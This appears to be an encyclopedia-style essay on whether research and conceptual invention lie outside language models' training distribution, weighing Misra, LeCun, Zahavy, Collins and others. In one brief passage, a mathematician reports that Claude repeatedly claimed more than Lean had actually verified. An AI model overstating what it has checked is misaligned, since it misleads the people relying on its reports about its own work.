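# Whether research and novel problem-solving are inherently out-of-distribution work for AI

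## The claim, and what out-of-distribution means

A machine-learning system learns from examples and then has to handle cases that were not among them. Its training distribution is the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind appeared. A case is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training distribution in a way that matters for the task. For example, road signs on a snowy night are OOD for a program that learned to recognize them from daylight photographs. Systems often do worse on such cases, sometimes far worse, and usually without warning.

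Since language models began to write working code and pass professional exams, researchers have disputed whether research is out-of-distribution (OOD) work for AI. Language models learn mostly from what people have written down, and a discovery is something nobody has written down yet. If that prevents them from making discoveries, people will have to keep doing the inventive part of science, strategy and alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend). Otherwise, AI systems could take over much of this work, including designing their own successors.

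The pessimistic case infers a lasting limit from persistent failure under novelty. Call it the ceiling argument:

1. Frontier research lies outside the training distribution of the models that would do it.
2. Models fail persistently on work outside their training distribution.
3. Nobody can leave work to a system that persistently fails at it.
4. Therefore research autonomy, meaning choosing, carrying out and judging research without a human correcting it, has a ceiling.

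The conclusion follows only if "outside" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2, and it is hard to give it the same meaning in both. The word "persistently" also matters, because a model that fails today and succeeds after the next round of training has not hit a ceiling. A defender of premise 2 therefore has to explain why more training and computing power would not help. In a thread on this question on the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis compares language models to a program that writes out proofs at random. The program would eventually prove any provable theorem, but nobody can wait that long. Language models might likewise be the wrong kind of system for conceptually new work, however much computing power they get.

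Premise 3, though intuitive, is weaker where failures are easy to catch. *What comes with cheap math?* is a researcher's account of doing mathematics with Anthropic's model Claude. The researcher asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Several times this exposed large gaps between what Claude had claimed and what Lean had verified. Despite these faults, the researcher could delegate much of the work to Claude.

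### How a language model learns

A language model begins as a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers feed it web pages, books, papers and computer code, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make this quantity small:

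L(θ) = − E over x from D of [ Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

D is the training distribution, x is a text from it, and p_θ is the probability that the model gives to token xₜ after the tokens before it. E is the average over texts, weighted by how often they occur. A mistake about a phrase that occurs a million times therefore adds a million times as much to the training loss as the same mistake about a phrase that occurs once. Training barely penalizes errors on texts that are rare in D, and doesn't penalize errors on texts that have zero probability under D.

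A model can still be right about cases that its training text did not contain. No model can store all of that text word for word, and the most compact way to predict many sums or rhymes is often to learn the rule behind them. The rule also applies to new sums and rhymes.

Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more probable. A checker is any procedure that tells right answers from wrong ones, such as Lean, an experiment or a set of tests for a computer program. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) calls 2025 the year of this kind of training and begins its account with the paper that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January on its model R1.

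RL trains a model on its own attempts, so its training isn't confined to human text. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2 of 100 attempts. Training on those two may raise the rate to 60 in 100, and the solutions may include steps that no person wrote, which then become part of the training distribution. But if all 100 attempts fail, there is nothing to reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. One point of disagreement between the camps is whether RL mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, or gives it new abilities over many rounds.

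A model can also use information from outside its training while it works. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, concluded that reasoning proved most useful for driving tools. The model plans several steps, runs a search or a program, and revises the plan based on the results. Those results can include a paper or a measurement that did not exist when training ended.

### Three senses of "outside"

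The sum 48,273,915,206 + 73,164,408,857 has almost certainly never appeared in a model's training set, because there are about 8 × 10²¹ pairs of eleven-digit numbers and training sets contain some tens of trillions of tokens. The sum is OOD only in the sense of being *unseen*. A model that has learned to carry digits will still answer 121,438,324,063. If a model gets it wrong, it has a poor grasp of carrying, but the error isn't evidence about whether it can come up with new ideas.

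Unseen problems can be much harder than sums. Mathematicians from Stanford, Columbia and other universities built a test called First Proof from ten research-level problems whose solutions they already knew (Anthropic, 2026). They chose problems unlikely to be in any model's training data. AI systems solved more than half of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

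An item is *shifted* when it comes from a different source than the training examples, or from a far rarer part of the same source. For example, training text contains many messages in a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, because internet forums have long used it to hide spoilers. A cipher that moves every letter eight places works the same way but hardly ever appears. A model may decode the thirteen-place cipher fluently and garble the eight-place one. This failure doesn't show that the model fails on unseen items, since it can read new thirteen-place messages, or that it lacks a concept, since the idea of shifting letters is common in the training text. Some practice with eight-place messages would probably fix it.

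The remaining sense is a *conceptual gap*, where the task needs an idea that the training data lacks. A model whose training text contained only the counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) would answer that no number can be added to 5 to get 3, and everything in that text would support its answer. To answer "−2", it would have to introduce a new kind of number. This is conceptual invention, which means introducing a concept, axiom or question that existing work does not contain and that changes what people can ask. A model may add any two counting numbers perfectly and still never invent a negative one.

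RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) makes a related distinction between computational discoveries, such as the protein structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold, and new conceptual ideas, such as natural selection or August Kekulé's realisation that benzene is a ring. In June 2025 its author knew of no language model that had produced a conceptual discovery like Kekulé's. The commentary also warns that "novel" is hard to define, because anyone can derive a new fact from a few well-known ones. The hard part is finding a new result that matters, and researchers judge what matters partly by taste and fashion.

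The ceiling argument seems to be several arguments, depending on what "outside" means. If it means unseen, premise 1 is true almost by definition, but premise 2 is false, since models can do long sums they have never seen. If it means shifted, premise 2 is fairly plausible, though the failure need not be permanent because more data of the right kind often fixes it. Premise 1 then has to be argued field by field, since some research problems closely resemble thousands of earlier ones. If it means across a conceptual gap, premise 2 is at its most plausible, but premise 1 covers only the part of research that needs conceptual invention. The argument goes wrong when "outside" means unseen in premise 1, which makes that premise obviously true, and across a conceptual gap in premise 2, which makes that one plausible.

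The historical record gives another reason to doubt that being unseen is what stops AI. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined dated series of discoveries to see whether AI had changed their pace. It found a clear change in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, but none in seven series of records for faster or better algorithms, including the chess program Stockfish and the speed of training a small language model. Every entry in these series was new when someone made it, so newness alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison is rough, though, because only two of the seven series include contributions from language models, and the lack of change may partly reflect where people have tried to use them.

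### Why the boundary is hard to find

An engineer can check whether a road-sign program was trained on images of snow by looking through its training photographs, but outsiders cannot do the same for the leading language models because their developers do not publish the training data. This also makes ordinary test results harder to interpret, since, as RAND notes, a high exam score may only mean that the questions were in the training set.

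A complete list of the training data would not settle whether a task is out-of-distribution, because the task may combine ideas that appear in the data only separately. The data may include no sonnet about plumbing regulations, but it does include sonnets and plumbing regulations. If combining them counts as in-distribution, then joining two theorems from distant fields might count too, and it becomes hard to name much human work that is out-of-distribution. If it counts as out-of-distribution, then models already do out-of-distribution work routinely.

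The difference between interpolation (answering between known examples) and extrapolation (answering beyond them) is clear when only one quantity is measured. A model trained on temperatures from 0 to 30 degrees interpolates at 20 and extrapolates at 45. The distinction is less useful for text, which varies in thousands of ways at once. If a new document has a 99% chance of falling within the familiar range on each of 1,000 independent features, its chance of doing so on all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Real features are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why nearly every new document is an extrapolation in some respect. This matters only if that respect is relevant to the task, and nobody has a general method for telling whether it is.

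Researchers can test whether a text is out-of-distribution by measuring the probability a model assigns to it. This test is nearly circular, since a low probability just means that the text is unfamiliar to the model. It is worse to conclude that a case was out-of-distribution because the model failed on it, since the label explains failures only if researchers can use it to predict them.

### The Wyeth and Demski exchange

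These ambiguities appeared in an exchange on LessWrong in early 2025. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, had written that language models had never done anything important. He said they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science".

The alignment researcher Abram Demski found it plausible, though not certain, that the true number was above zero, and asked for examples. Demski had heard of one secondhand. A chemist stuck on a step in a synthesis asked a language model for help, and it gave a causal explanation of the problem and suggested a change that worked. The chemist then searched for the idea online and could not find it. A rumour about a failed search is thin evidence, and Demski described the conclusion drawn from it as weak.

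Demski also cited an experiment as a reason to expect such cases. Researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and some known ones. The model could then state that the city was Paris, although no single example contained that fact. Demski granted that the set-up was artificial, since people already knew the answer.

Wyeth accepted that models solve problems they have never seen, but thought they do so by standard methods, which is different from doing novel research. In the terms used above, Wyeth granted success on unseen items and denied it across conceptual gaps. When asked what would count, Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture would, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose, and added that the standard was "conceptual knowledge production". These are two different standards, because a proof can settle an old conjecture using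 only existing methods.

Other participants proposed candidates, but each met an objection. In DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model wrote millions of programs while an evolutionary search kept the best, and a few of them produced a record-sized solution to a known problem in combinatorics. Someone discounted this because the model was only one specialised part of a larger system. In a paper by the mathematicians Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, language models had suggested a conjecture and found a more elegant proof of it than the human one, but the humans had proved it first and had picked the elegant proof out of many wrong ones. One participant answered that mathematicians also think up five half-baked ideas, throw out four and credit themselves with an insight. Wyeth admitted to being slightly swayed.

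Wyeth has since moved much further. In mid-2025 Wyeth still put the chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years below 50%. That September, GPT-5 supplied a key step in a proof by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Wyeth wrote that this might be the last time the original claim could be defended, but was less impressed after a person found a better step. Wyeth later admitted underestimating how far reasoning models would scale, but still saw no very convincing original insight from them. In 2026 Wyeth lost a bet with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about the length of the tasks that models can complete, and now considers very short timelines more likely than not. Losing that bet did not commit Wyeth to any view about insight. But the proofs of open conjectures that AI systems produced in 2026 pass the first of Wyeth's two tests, and Demski's guess was right. Whether any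 of those proofs passes the second test is harder to decide.

The forum post that introduced the essay *LLM Daydreaming* accepted that models had produced some insights and asked whether they could do so at least semi-reliably. It added that being unable to do something in practice can be nearly as limiting as being fundamentally unable to do it. For research autonomy, how reliably models produce insights matters more than whether they can produce any, because a laboratory needs good ideas regularly.

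Researchers who think AI has such a ceiling argue that models cannot get far from their training data, or that science needs concepts that existing text cannot supply. Their most direct opponents answer that most discovery consists of recombining known ideas and testing the results, and that models now do both. Others think both sides are arguing about the wrong thing, and that AI research will go as far as its answers can be checked.

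## The view that models cannot go beyond their training data

The simplest reason to expect a limit is that a language model should do well where its training text was plentiful and have little to draw on where there was none. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has given this statistical argument a mathematical form. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, also doubts that language models can take science very far, though mostly for other reasons. He also co-wrote the main objection to the simplest version of the statistical argument.

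### Misra's map

Misra came to the subject through a 2020 project to let fans question a large database of cricket statistics in plain English. Misra invented a small query language for the project, so the language was not in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3. Given a few English questions with their translations into the language, GPT-3 translated a new question correctly. In the podcast episode *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (AI + a16z, 2026), Misra said that before the examples, GPT-3 gave high probability only to ordinary English words, and that each example raised the probability of words from the query language until the right ones had nearly all of it.

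Misra explains this by picturing a language model as an enormous table. Each row is a possible prompt, and the columns give the probability of every possible next token. The row for "protein" gives sizable probabilities to "synthesis" and "shake", and either word leads to a new row, one about biology and the other about gyms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the table would have about 10³⁷⁵⁹² rows. No computer could store it, so the model keeps a compressed version and works out missing rows from the ones it has learned. Misra calls the compressed version a manifold, meaning a smaller surface inside a vast space. A caption in Misra's essay *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops* (2026) describes a map that knows everything it has seen, "and nothing beyond its edge".

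There is good evidence that models are accurate on the kinds of problem they were trained on. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small models on puzzles with known exact answers. In one puzzle, a secret rule pairs each of twenty inputs with a different one of twenty outputs. The model sees the pairs one at a time and has to predict the next output. After 17 pairs, three outputs remain, so each should get a probability of one third. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules and the training used only 100,000, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Its uncertainty still matched the exact value to within about a thousandth of a bit.

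This result concerns rules that were *unseen*, in the sense of the previous section. Every test rule came from the same source as the training rules, so the experiment could not show what happens past the edge. The theory behind it does suggest where an edge might come from. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a model with unlimited data and capacity would learn to weigh hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

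p(θ | c) ∝ π(θ) × p(c | θ)

Here θ is a hypothesis, c is the evidence in the prompt, and π(θ) is how often tasks of that kind appeared in training. If π(θ) is zero, the product is zero whatever the evidence. Suppose a model was trained only on coins that land heads 50% or 90% of the time. After 1,000 tosses with 300 heads, it will infer 50%, because a 30% coin is not among its hypotheses.

If π(θ) is tiny rather than zero, enough evidence can still make the hypothesis probable. A hypothesis that starts at odds of one to a billion reaches even odds after 30 independent observations that are each twice as likely if it is true as if it is false, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. Misra's argument therefore depends on whether a new scientific idea has no weight in a model or very little. Nobody knows how to determine this for a real language model, which has no explicit list of hypotheses.

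Misra's short note *Language models* (2025) predicts that a model trained on physics from before 1915 would never derive relativity, even with unlimited computing power. The model could refine Newton's theory and connect known results, but it could not reject absolute time and propose spacetime. The date is a mistake, or at least makes the test easier than Misra intends, because Einstein rejected absolute time in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski proposed spacetime in 1908. Both ideas would be in the training text, and only general relativity would be missing. The podcast's host, Martin Casado, suggested that if nearly every text supports one view and a few observations support another, the model returns to the view that most of the text supports. Misra agreed and said the model would treat the observations as anomalies.

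The essay also argues from the digits of pi. They look random, and nobody could guess the next one from the statistics of the earlier ones, but a very short program produces them all from the sum 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). Misra holds that deep learning picks up statistical patterns in outputs and does not find the program that generates them. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with the pairing puzzle. A model that gives the right probabilities for rules it has never seen has learned a procedure for eliminating used outputs, and that procedure is a program in the ordinary sense. Misra could still be right that training misses programs whose outputs show no regularity, or programs that only a few texts contain evidence of.

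A case from March 2026 shows how hard the view is to test. The computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that a language model had helped with a problem about Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point once and return to the start. The model found solutions for one odd number after another, recording what it had learned each time, and Knuth then wrote the general proof. Misra took this as confirmation of the view, saying that the mathematics of such cycles was already well represented in the training data, so the model only had to find the right connection. That may be true, but without a way to determine beforehand what a model can reach from its training data, a supporter can say that any success was within reach.

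Misra thinks the limit applies to current models, not to AI in general. *Columbia CS Professor* (2025) quotes Misra as saying that current models "navigate, they do not create", and that creating would take "an architectural advance". Misra wants models that keep learning after training and represent causes as well as correlations, and expects language models to be part of such a system.

### What LeCun thinks is missing

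LeCun's complaints are more about engineering. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun and Manyika discuss what language models lack for science. The complaint closest to Misra's is about what LeCun calls the long tail. Developers pay experts to write good answers and train the model on them, but there is no end to the questions people might ask. A model that had seemed very clever can miss something basic when asked a version of a question that training did not cover. In the terms of the previous section, these cases are *shifted*, and more examples would fix each of them, but LeCun argues that buying enough examples would be absurdly expensive.

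LeCun also says that a pure language model does not search. It produces one token after another, whereas an intelligent system facing a new problem would generate possible solutions, evaluate them and keep the best. LeCun accepts that some systems built on language models do this by writing many candidate answers and rating them, but calls it a very primitive form of search. LeCun notes that a computer can rate programs and mathematical proofs. This concession matters because models that work with tools are not pure language models in LeCun's sense.

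LeCun's deeper objection is that language models learn to predict every detail of their input, whereas science consists largely of finding descriptions that leave out whatever nobody can predict. The gas law PV = nRT, for example, relates pressure, volume and temperature while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. LeCun instead wants a *world model*, which takes the present state and a possible action and predicts the next state in an abstract form. A system with such a model could simulate an experiment or a plan before carrying it out.

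LeCun himself says that predicting details is hardest for video and other measurements of the physical world. A model can assign a probability to each word in a finite list, but nobody can compute a useful distribution over all possible video frames. The argument is therefore stronger for robotics and laboratory science than for mathematics or programming.

LeCun acted on this view by leaving Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he explained the move at a conference in July 2026, where he called large language models a dead end. On 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, they claim that a small model can represent the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If they are right, that is a good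 reason to build world models, but it does not show that the larger model cannot do research. LeCun did not change his mind when a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude in November. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, quoted his reply that an AI which still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. Driving is a fair test of a world model, but proving theorems does not require the ability to drive.

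LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, including science. Until then, he expects AI systems to work like research assistants or doctoral students, with a scientist choosing what they study. He denies that this would limit the science they could do.

### The Novelty Horizon

Three researchers at two Kenyan universities have tried to define the edge exactly and to test a model beyond it. According to Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, a task lies beyond a model's Novelty Horizon if it meets at least one of three conditions:

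- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data do not contain.
- It concerns events or data that first became available after training ended.

In two dimensions, a convex hull is like the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around nails in a board, including the band itself. Equivalently, it is the set of all weighted averages of the nails' positions. Suppose a program learns rents from three flats: one of 50 square metres that is 10 years old, one of 100 square metres that is 10 years old, and one of 50 square metres that is 50 years old. On a chart of size against age, their convex hull is a triangle. A flat of 60 square metres that is 20 years old lies inside it, as a blend of 55% of the first flat, 20% of the second and 25% of the third. A flat of 90 square metres that is 40 years old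 lies outside, even though the training data includes both a larger flat and an older one.

In their definition, Kimuya and colleagues treat "lies beyond the horizon" as equivalent to "the model cannot reliably do it", which assumes what an experiment should establish. The condition about later information also covers yesterday's football scores, but a model can look those up, and a person who had not heard them would not know them either.

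For the experiment, Kimuya and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to generate measurements of a short circuit: voltage, current, resistance and power over ten minutes. The real circuit, which they had measured in earlier work, contained diodes that limit the voltage. They model the voltage v across the short circuit as

v = iR + nV ln(i/I)

where i is the current, R the resistance of the metal path, V about 0.026 volts at room temperature, and n and I properties of the diode. In the first term, doubling the current doubles the voltage. In the second, doubling the current adds only about 0.018 volts when n is 1. Kimuya and colleagues place the ordinary resistor inside the horizon and the combination of diodes, short circuit and sensor noise outside it.

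In the unguided condition, GPT-5.2 received only the circuits' normal voltages and currents. In the guided condition, it also received the full procedure, including the types of diode and sensor. In both conditions it wrote a program that simulated the experiment, and in a parallel test it wrote the numbers out directly.

None of the results looked like real measurements. In the laboratory data, resistance differed from voltage divided by current by about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms, because real readings are noisy. In the simulated data, the difference was only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, a computer's rounding error, because the program had calculated resistance by dividing voltage by current. The guided data also had far too many extreme values. Kurtosis, which measures such values and is near 0 for ordinary noise, was 65 in the guided data and above 200 in some of the directly written data. The guided voltages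 were all below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect.

These failures are real and are a good reason not to accept invented data as evidence, but they can be explained more simply than by the horizon. In the unguided condition, nobody had told GPT-5.2 that there were diodes. In the guided condition, its program included diodes that switched on when the voltage would otherwise pass about 0.7 volts. But the program also set the resistance of the short circuit at 0.02 ohms or less, so reaching 0.7 volts would take at least 35 amperes, in circuits that normally carried half an ampere or less. The diodes probably never switched on. This looks like a bad choice of numbers that checking the output would have exposed, and a missing concept isn't needed to explain it. The guided data also went wrong inside the low-voltage range, where Kimuya and colleagues expected the model to cope.

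The paper also lacks a human comparison. An electrical engineer working from the same prompts, without a circuit to measure, might also have produced implausibly tidy numbers. The paper's description of the model is unreliable too, since it dates GPT-5.2 to March 2024, long before OpenAI released even GPT-5. Most importantly for the statistical argument, Kimuya and colleagues do not measure where the circuit lies relative to the hull. They argue in words that no blend of textbook resistors, textbook diodes and random noise would reproduce it.

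### Why nearly everything lies outside the hull

Even a correct measurement of whether a problem lies outside the training data would prove little about whether a model can solve it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that when data have many dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the convex hull of the old ones. Models that recognise new photographs correctly are therefore extrapolating in this sense nearly all the time.

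An item can count as extrapolation even when a model has trained on every other possible item. Suppose each item has 30 yes-or-no features, written as 1 or 0, which gives 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible items, and a model trains on all of them except the one whose features are all 1. That item's features add up to 30, while those of every other item add up to at most 29. Any weighted average of the other items therefore also adds up to at most 29, so the missing item lies outside their convex hull, the set of all such averages. The same reasoning works for any other missing item if 0 and 1 are swapped in the features where it has a 0. The training data include 30 items that differ from the missing one in a single feature. If the task is to count the 1s, the model will probably get the missing item right, even though it counts as extrapolation.

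Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They examined a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the 512 numbers it uses to represent each picture. With 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, about 90% of new ImageNet pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They also cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the old ones only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d old points, which is about 10¹³ for 100 dimensions.

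Models are outside the hull when they succeed as well as when they fail, so being outside it cannot explain their failures. The first condition of the Novelty Horizon therefore fails as a test of difficulty. The same objection is much weaker against Misra's argument, which relies on a manifold, a curved surface that the model has learned. It does not affect LeCun's criticisms about search and world models.

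### Distance from what the model has learned

Supporters of the statistical view can reply that distance from the training data does matter, but that it should be measured in the model's own representation rather than by the convex hull. On a winding road between two towns, every point lies between the towns for someone driving along it, but hardly any point lies on the straight line between them, which is the towns' convex hull. A network that has learned the road can easily handle new points along it.

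Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits and simple photographs. Each network represented an image as 128 numbers just before classifying it. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress these and found that 8 numbers, or even 4, were enough to preserve accuracy. In this smaller space, most new images did lie inside the hull. But closeness to the training images predicted correct answers better than being inside the hull did, and the effect was stronger in better networks. This suggests that good networks succeed by representing data so that new cases are close to old ones.

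Other measurements disagree about whether new images fall inside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found them a significant distance outside it, even when a network described each image with 64 numbers. The disagreement probably comes from the number of dimensions, since the share inside the hull fell quickly between 10 and 30 dimensions in Balestriero's experiment. Closeness is also hard to judge by eye. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that two images can be close in their pixels and far apart in a network's representation, or the reverse.

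All these distances come from image classifiers. The closest work on language models is *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), in which Misra and the same colleagues looked inside much larger models and found geometric patterns like those in their small ones. They do not claim that these models compute exact Bayesian answers for ordinary language. The patterns describe how a model organises its uncertainty, not how far a research problem lies from its training text. Measuring that distance would require the unpublished training text and an agreed way to represent a research problem as a point.

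Even a good measure of distance from the training data would not establish a limit on what models can do, because further training changes the representation and therefore the distances. Research also takes many steps, so a model that can only move a short distance at each step might still reach a result far from its training data. Each line of a long proof may resemble thousands of lines in the training data even if the final theorem resembles nothing there. The statistical view is strongest where no chain of familiar steps leads to the answer, as with the invention of negative numbers.

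## The view that science needs concepts that existing text cannot supply

Historians of science have long studied conceptual change, of which the invention of negative numbers is a small example. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science from scientific revolutions. In normal science, researchers work on puzzles left open by a shared paradigm. A paradigm is a body of theory, methods and model solutions that determines which questions are worth asking and what counts as an answer. In a revolution, researchers replace the paradigm, and the questions change too. Before 1905, for example, physicists tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light waves. After they accepted Einstein's special relativity, they had no reason to think the ether existed.

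Data collected to answer one paradigm's questions may leave out what the next paradigm needs. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in the mid-nineteenth century and found that they fell with height above the Thames. Farr thought that bad air collected on low ground. In fact, the low districts were closer to the contaminated river. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak but could never have arrived at a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded one. However, another London physician, John Snow, worked out that cholera spread through water by comparing deaths among the customers of different water companies, long before most doctors accepted that a microbe caused it. This took a new idea, and Snow also had to go from door to door to learn which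 company supplied which house, because no archive held that information.

### Zahavy's missing jump

*LLMs can't jump* (2026), by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, makes the most detailed case that language models cannot take such a step. It begins with a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine, with sense experience at the bottom and the axioms of a theory at the top. Scientists deduce consequences from the axioms and compare them with experience, but no logical path leads from experience up to the axioms, which scientists reach by an intuitive jump.

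Zahavy identifies the jump with abduction, or guessing a hypothesis that would explain the facts. Suppose the rule is that rain wets the street. Someone who knows the rule and hears rain can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who sees a wet street after every rainfall can infer the rule by induction. Someone who knows the rule and sees a wet street may guess, by abduction, that it has rained. Language models make this everyday kind of guess whenever they read an error message and suggest which line of a program caused it. Zahavy also counts guessing a new rule as abduction, and the argument depends on this wider meaning.

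Zahavy then argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Induction needs data that the old theory fits badly, and there was hardly any. Newton's theory has two kinds of mass: inertial mass mᵢ, which resists acceleration, and gravitational mass m_g, on which gravity pulls. A falling body obeys

mᵢa = m_g g

so if the two masses are equal, everything falls with the same acceleration, a = g. Experiments had confirmed that they are equal to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers had tried to explain by an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system built to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost nothing to reduce. It would sooner have added Vulcan than changed the geometry of space.

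Zahavy grants that an AI could plausibly deduce that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, and that it could derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even have done so faster than Einstein did. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but they rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about static gravitational fields, and finding the mistake took two years. But Zahavy thinks a language model could not have supplied the equivalence principle, the assumption Einstein started from.

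Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of. Objects also fall at the same rate under gravity. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, acceleration and gravity are physically equivalent, and he made this an axiom from which other results could be deduced. For example, a ray of light takes 10⁻⁸ seconds to cross a box 3 metres wide. If the box starts from rest and accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared, it rises by ½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres in that time, so relative to the physicist the ray bends down by that much. By the axiom, gravity must bend light too. The distance is smaller than a proton, and nobody could have found the effect by looking for patterns in the measurements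 of the time.

According to Zahavy, Einstein could make the jump because he knew what falling and being pushed feel like, whereas a language model has only words about them. Like LeCun, Zahavy proposes a world model as the remedy, but insists that it be interactive. A video generator may show an apple falling only because apples in its training videos usually fall. In a system such as DeepMind's Genie, an agent can act on the simulated scene, and a later version might let the agent cut the cable of a lift and see what happens inside. Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences and says mathematics would need a different kind of simulation.

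The proposed remedy doesn't quite address the problem Zahavy describes. An ordinary Newtonian simulation already gives the right result for the box, and a language model can write one as a short program. The simulation shows that the two situations look alike, but someone still has to propose that the likeness is a law of nature. Physicists before Einstein didn't propose it, though they had felt themselves fall and had known for centuries that all bodies fall alike. It's also unclear whether text lacked the necessary ideas, since textbooks already stated that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Zahavy offers no experiment on whether a model could combine these ideas, and the evidence cited for models' general weakness includes studies from 2024 in which they struggled with arithmetic.

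There is better evidence that a model can predict accurately without understanding. In an experiment that both Zahavy and Djajadikerta cite, researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the orbits well, but its predictions implied a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. That model was trained only on orbits, whereas *EurekaBench* (October 2026) tested agents that could run long series of experiments and propose mechanisms to explain what they observed. The agents beat human scientists at prediction but fell well short of them at deriving scientific insights. The paper attributes this shortfall partly to an excessive focus on predictive accuracy. If that is right, different training might correct it.

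*The Socratic PAUSE* (November 2026), a paper on protecting human judgement as AI speeds up science, argues that AI now contributes to every step in Einstein's diagram, though not equally well. According to Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models*, Zahavy's argument shows only that language and formal reasoning may not be enough on their own. The evidence supports that reading much better than Zahavy's own claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

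### Collins on closed groups of experts

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent much of his career among physicists who hunt for gravitational waves, thinks AI lacks membership of such a group. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, published in September 2026, he accepts that computers make real discoveries, including some that people could not, when they work in a closed space with clean data or fixed rules. But somebody first has to close the space. In the 1980s, a program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. It found a pattern in figures that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and what would count as a result.

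Some sciences come close to being closed spaces. Collins calls a science hypernormal when its researchers no longer disagree about what exists in their field or how to study it, so progress consists of solving many similar puzzles. The main example is molecular biology, including the prediction of protein structures. Collins expects machines to do well there.

Collins thinks that scientists sometimes meet problems their vocabulary does not cover, and that they invent new language for them together. In 1913, the chemist Frederick Soddy needed a word for atoms that differ in weight but behave alike chemically, and an acquaintance, Margaret Todd, suggested "isotope" in conversation. A language model can easily coin and define a word, but the word becomes part of a science only when other scientists find that they need it. In his view, knowledge belongs to such groups rather than to individuals,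 much as English belongs to all its speakers.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example of what such groups know. Collins had sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had achieved little, and the paper resembled the work of cranks who reject relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn this kind of judgement mostly by talking to one another, and that new knowledge also takes shape mostly in talk. Language models learn from what people write down, most of which comes after that talk.

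Some of those reasons are in writing. A model with a citation database could check the journal, the author's record and how often the two cite each other, although it would still have to decide how much self-citation is too much. The point about unrecorded talk is stronger, but it concerns what models have access to. Collins and Thorne say that models "cannot or do not currently" reach such discussions, and they count emails and text messages among colleagues as part of the conversation. A laboratory that let an AI system read its messages and transcribe its meetings would give the system much of that conversation.

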